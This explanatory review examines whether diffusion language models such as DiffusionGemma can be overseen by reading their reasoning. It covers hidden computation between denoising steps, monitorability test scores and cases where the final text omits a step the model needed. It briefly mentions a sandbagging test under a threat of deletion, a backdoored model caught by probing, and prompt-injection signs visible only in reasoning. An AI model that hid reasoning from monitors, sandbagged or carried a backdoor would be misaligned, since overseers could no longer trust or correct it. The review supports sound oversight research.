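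Many overseers rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, signs of prompt injection (instructions planted in material that the model reads) often appear only there. Proposals for showing that a capable system is safe to deploy also depend heavily on monitoring this reasoning. But a model can write plausible reasoning that leaves out what influenced its answer. Circuit research could eventually provide an independent check, though it has not yet produced a working tool for this. If a model followed an instruction in a document, for example, an overseer could look for the attention heads that carried the instruction to the answer.

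Nearly all the research that such a check would build on comes from autoregressive models, and parts of it don't hold for other models. The standard test for induction heads would give a score of zero to a head in LLaDA that copied perfectly. Blocking the strongest attention sink ruins Llama's performance on school math problems but barely affects LLaDA's. An overseer who used the same tools unchanged on a diffusion model could easily miss a mechanism or look for it in the wrong place.

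The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that overseers need to know about mechanisms. Reading the text a model writes may be enough if that text is sufficiently informative. DiffusionGemma is a good test of this because part of what it passes from one denoising step to the next isn't text.

### How much computation happens out of sight?

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations a model can carry out without producing something people can read. It counts only operations that must happen one after another. For example, adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a circuit that adds pairs in parallel needs only three rounds, so its serial depth is 3.

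Gemma 4 produces a readable token after every pass through its layers. If a problem needs a longer chain of operations than one pass allows, the model has to write out intermediate results, which a monitor can read. DiffusionGemma can process the same 256 positions up to 48 times before it finalizes any text. Between steps, it passes on the current tokens and, through self-conditioning, a vector for each position that blends its latest predictions. People can read the tokens, but reading the vectors takes further work.

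The researchers calculated upper bounds on opaque serial depth for texts of 256,000 tokens, once assuming that people can read the states between steps and once assuming that they can't.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 26B A4B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 13,750 | 0.6 |
| DiffusionGemma, readable states | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, unreadable states, 48 steps | 608,016 | 28.6 |

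The figure of 28.6 applies only if the model uses all 48 steps. In practice, the sampler stops once the average entropy is 0.005 or less and the most likely tokens are the same as in the previous step, according to *DiffusionGemma Technical Report*. This usually takes 12 to 16 steps. The two bounds for DiffusionGemma imply that each extra step adds 12,435 to the depth, so a typical run would be about 8 to 10 times as deep as Gemma.

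Even these ratios are approximate. They come from an automatic tool that counts a sorting operation mixture-of-experts models use to group tokens by sub-network. The sorting only improves efficiency and doesn't add to the true depth, but it is probably why the 26-billion-parameter Gemma has a higher bound than the 31-billion-parameter one. Calculating by hand without the sorting gives a ratio roughly equal to the number of steps. By either method, DiffusionGemma can do far more hidden computation than Gemma if the states between steps are unreadable, but hardly any more if they are readable.

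### Reducing the hidden states to a few tokens

To test whether the vectors contain more than readable guesses, the researchers removed most of the information from them. In one version, they kept only the tokens with at least 3% probability at each position and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary.

In an invented example, the model gives "rates" a probability of 0.75, "prices" 0.15 and "fares" 0.02, with the remaining 0.08 spread over all other tokens. The altered vector keeps the first two values and divides the other 0.10 equally among all the remaining tokens. The next step then receives the same value for "fares" as for "purple", although the model gave "fares" a higher probability. At most 33 tokens can pass the 3% threshold at any position, and usually far fewer will.

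When the researchers altered the vectors this way at every position and step, DiffusionGemma did as well as before on tests of programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position, whatever their probability, also preserved its performance.

This is good evidence that the model doesn't need a hidden code in the less likely tokens to solve such problems. It doesn't rule out that the unaltered model sometimes uses one, because a model can do without information it normally uses. The change could also have done real damage on a few questions without much affecting the average, and the researchers list finding such cases as an open problem.

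A short list of tokens helps an overseer only if the tokens make sense. The researchers therefore ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from real users and compared the tokens at each step with the final text. They counted a token as explained if it matched a final token at the same position or up to ten positions away, or was one of the 50 tokens closest in meaning to such a token. With the 3% threshold, more than 85% of tokens were explained, even at the first steps. Most of the information passed between steps therefore seems to be guesses about the text the model is about to write.

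The definition is broad, but not so broad that chance could explain the result. It covers 21 positions with up to 51 tokens each, or about 1,070 of the 262,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Common tokens such as commas will match more easily because one is nearly always nearby.

The top-eight version was less reassuring. Late in generation, one token usually has nearly all the probability, and the other seven are often unrelated to the text. Those seven are probably noise, but the researchers couldn't rule out that they carry information. The 3% threshold is therefore better support for the ratio of 1.1. The researchers still don't consider the argument conclusive, because people could label a vector as readable but misunderstand what the model uses it for.

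### Can a monitor tell what influenced an answer?

The study also tested oversight directly, using a published set of monitorability tests. In these tests, a monitor reads what a model writes and tries to infer something about how the model reached its answer.

Most of these tests change the prompt. The experimenter might add a hint to a multiple-choice question, or add the user's own opinion to a story the model has to judge. If the change affects the model's answers, the monitor should detect the influence from the text. In another kind of test, every solution to a problem depends on a known theorem, and the monitor looks for evidence that the model used it. The score multiplies the share of cases the monitor catches by the share of other cases it clears. A monitor that caught 80% and cleared 90% would score 0.72.

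DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores, which means a monitor could detect the influence of a hint in the prompt about equally well in both models. The monitor did not need information about the models' circuits to do this.

But only six of the 12 published tests could contribute to the comparison. On five of the others, at least one of the models didn't respond enough to the change in the prompt. These included a test of whether a model deliberately gives wrong answers when threatened with deletion for showing dangerous knowledge. The remaining test removes the image from a question about a chart and checks whether the model falsely claims to have done the task. DiffusionGemma never made that false claim, so there was nothing for a monitor to detect. The scores don't show how well a monitor would catch deliberate deception.

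DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning than Gemma on every test, and earlier work with the same tests found that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. DiffusionGemma might therefore have scored higher if it had written as much as Gemma. The researchers couldn't equalise the lengths because developers can't set how long either model reasons.

On the other hand, DiffusionGemma works like an autoregressive model from one canvas to the next. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives an average answer length of about 6,400 tokens, or 25 canvases, on the AIME mathematics problems, so the model has to put its progress into readable text about 24 times before the last canvas. Reasoning that fits inside a single canvas could be much harder to follow, and we couldn't tell that from the scores.

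The researchers propose new tests in which the model reasons in fewer than 256 tokens. These seem feasible because, with thinking switched off, DiffusionGemma solves 95.8% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems in an average of 298 tokens, slightly more than one canvas. The tests would matter more if future models used larger canvases.

### Reasoning that the final text leaves out

The researchers followed the model's predictions from step to step on a few prompts to see what can happen inside a canvas. They chose the most interesting cases they found and didn't measure how common each behaviour is.

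In one case, they asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and told the model to answer before giving its reasons. By the fourth step its best guess was 9. Over the next three steps it worked out the square roots of 400 and 800 in the reasoning below the answer, and the answer changed to 8. (The squares run from 21² to 28². Nine would be right if 400 itself counted.)

An autoregressive model can't do this, because it has already fixed its answer when it starts on the reasons. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives a similar example, a calculation whose answer is −25. Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself. DiffusionGemma also started with −1, but it changed this to −15 and then to −25 as it filled in the steps, and its final text gives only −25 as the answer.

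The reasons in the text about squares helped to produce the answer, but someone who read only the finished text could take them for a justification added later, because they come after the answer. The opposite can also happen, if the model settles on an answer at once and fills in a convincing explanation over many further steps. The final texts might look the same, but a record of the steps would distinguish them. Diffusion could make oversight easier in this respect, since an autoregressive model always writes in the same order and its text gives no such clue. However, revision isn't reliable, and the researchers also saw the model keep a wrong early answer, especially when changing it would have meant shifting the words that followed.

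The model sometimes predicts a word before it predicts the word's exact position. When the researchers asked for a function to classify sequences of brackets, the model gave "bracket" some probability at many neighbouring positions in the function's description before the word appeared in its final positions. They call this token smearing. It didn't occur when the model had to continue a Collatz sequence, where each number depends on the one before, so the model couldn't predict later numbers in advance.

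Whole phrases can overlap in the same way. Early in the question about squares, the model gave about equal probability to a version with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer, which moved every later word one position along. This is harder for a monitor to read, because the model gives separate probabilities for each position, and these don't show which words belong together. In this example, the overlap affected only spacing. The researchers suspect that the model may also hold two versions with different meanings at once, but they found no convincing evidence.

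The clearest challenge to oversight came from a number sequence in which each term depends on earlier ones. The prompt told the model to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units position. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, for example, "5, 8, 13, 21" would become "5, 8, 1Gold, 21", but the model would still need the 13 to calculate 21. In some runs, DiffusionGemma first wrote the 3, used it to work out the later terms, and replaced it with "Gold" once those terms were stable. The finished text therefore doesn't show a digit that was necessary for the computation. In other runs, the model failed to replace the 3.

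This example is harmless, and a reader can infer what must have happened from the rule in the prompt. But the same process could in principle hide a step that matters. A monitor could catch it by reading the intermediate predictions as well as the final text, though twelve steps would give it about 12 times as many tokens to read, even if it saw only the best guess at each position. The researchers haven't tested whether reading the intermediate predictions helps. If it does, they suggest, diffusion models could be easier to monitor than autoregressive ones.

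These cases also show why *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* goes too far when it cites the study, along with another, as evidence that self-conditioning leaves the model's "algorithmic transparency" intact. The study distinguishes being able to read the states between steps from being able to reconstruct the process that connects them, and it calls only the second algorithmic transparency. It has fairly strong evidence that people can read the states, but only a handful of examples concerning the process, which it says diffusion makes harder to reconstruct.

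### Is it too early to study these models?

Nearly all the language models people use are autoregressive, which is a good reason to keep most interpretability research on them. It is a weaker reason to ignore diffusion models, because research tools take years to build and check, while a company can release a new model at any time.

The share of diffusion models could also grow. *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* suggests that they may suit newer chips, whose computing power is growing faster than their data transfer speed, but it leaves testing under realistic traffic to future work. Other designs also move reasoning out of text, for example by feeding a model's internal vectors back into its first layer. It is uncertain whether leading models will use any of these designs. Writing a single token discards most of what a model has computed, so developers have an incentive to pass on vectors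 instead. But models learn to reason in words from human text, and getting them to stop would probably take much more training.

Another objection is that converted models may retain circuits that researchers already understand. DiffusionGemma is the strongest example because it still processes its prompt from left to right, as Gemma 4 does. Google's toolkit for adapting the model also includes the ordinary next-token loss for the part that processes the prompt. The standard test for induction heads should therefore still work on that part.

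The objection is less convincing for the part that writes the answer. Before conversion, the Gemma weights couldn't denoise text, so the inherited circuits weren't enough. A moderate amount of training then produced good answers without thinking, which suggests that the model reused much of what it had. In the models that Kong and colleagues compared, some of the strongest connections also survived conversion, but most didn't. Inherited circuits are therefore a useful place for researchers to start, but each one has to be checked again.

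There is also reason to doubt that circuits in tiny models can help anyone oversee a large one. Catruna and Radoi present their small models as a foundation for understanding larger ones. Their induction circuit has the best evidence, but they studied only masked diffusion, while DiffusionGemma, the released model with the most thorough transparency study, uses uniform noise. The monitorability tests also did not depend on any circuit.

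Small models are still useful for testing interpretability methods. If researchers already know which heads in a small model copy a word, they can check whether a new method finds them before trusting it on a model where nobody knows which heads do this. Researchers need new methods for DiffusionGemma because the logit lens, which turns internal vectors into likely tokens, worked on the states between denoising steps, but they struggled to get useful results from it at the layers within a step.

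Internal methods may also detect problems that the text doesn't show. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026), which compares models that reason in text with models that reason in vectors, cites a case where probing the vectors revealed misaligned reasoning behind an answer that looked aligned. That model had a planted backdoor, so we can't assume the same probe would work on a problem that arose by itself.

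### Diffusion as a basis for interpretable models

Some researchers see diffusion as an opportunity for oversight. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) argue that diffusion is a better starting point than autoregression for models designed to be interpretable. They work at Guide Labs, which builds such models, and their example is Steerling-8B, a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters.

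Their main reason is the mask token. To measure how much a word in the prompt matters, we would like to remove it and see how the output changes. In an ordinary autoregressive model, deleting the word shifts everything after it, and a blank or random replacement may be unlike anything in training. A masked diffusion model has learned in training what to predict when a word is missing. The importance of word $i$ for an output token $y$ is then

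$$\alpha_i=\ell_y(x)-\ell_y(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $\ell_y(x)$ is the score that the model gives $y$ before the softmax and $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text with word $i$ masked. If masking "bank" lowers the score of "rates" from 8 to 3 (invented figures), the importance of "bank" is 5.

Diffusion models have this advantage only if they use masking. DiffusionGemma has no mask token and always receives its prompt intact, so it has no comparable way to represent a missing word. Even with a mask token, the measure can mislead. If the prompt contains the same clue twice, masking either copy alone may change little, even though the model needs at least one of them.

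Madsen and colleagues give two further reasons. A diffusion model predicts several tokens together, which suits ideas that take a phrase to express. It can also fill positions in any order, so a developer can strengthen an idea without forcing the model to express it in the next word.

Steerling-8B adds a concept module between the transformer and the output. The module splits the score of each possible token into contributions from named concepts and a remainder:

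$$\ell_y=\sum_c \phi_c(y)+\rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$ and $\rho(y)$ is the part that no concept accounts for. In an invented example, a score of 8 for "rates" might consist of 5 from "central banking", 1 from "news reporting" and a remainder of 2. The split is exact because the model calculates its output by adding these parts. A developer can also change the output without retraining by strengthening or weakening a concept.

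To train the module, the company labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with about 33,700 concepts. Another language model had named the concepts, so the researchers asked people to rate how well each name fitted the concept's most typical words. The names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by people, though this part of the study covered only 34 concepts. Even a good name doesn't guarantee that a variable inside the model represents only the named concept. Madsen and colleagues note that a variable labelled "sports" could also carry hidden information about gender.

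The loss in performance seems modest. In the company's own results, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar open models that had used 2 to 16 times as much training compute. The researchers also added the same kind of concept module to autoregressive models, and the measures of interpretability improved with training compute there too, so the experiments are better evidence for building in a concept module than for choosing diffusion.

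The module also doesn't explain how a model learns from its prompt. It comes after the transformer's layers, so the attention heads have already matched, copied and combined information before it reaches the module. Masking words one at a time would show that "rates" in the prompt affected the answer, but not whether an induction head had copied it. Masking may be enough for an overseer who wants to know which part of a prompt changed an answer, but predicting the effect of an untried prompt would also require knowing the mechanism.
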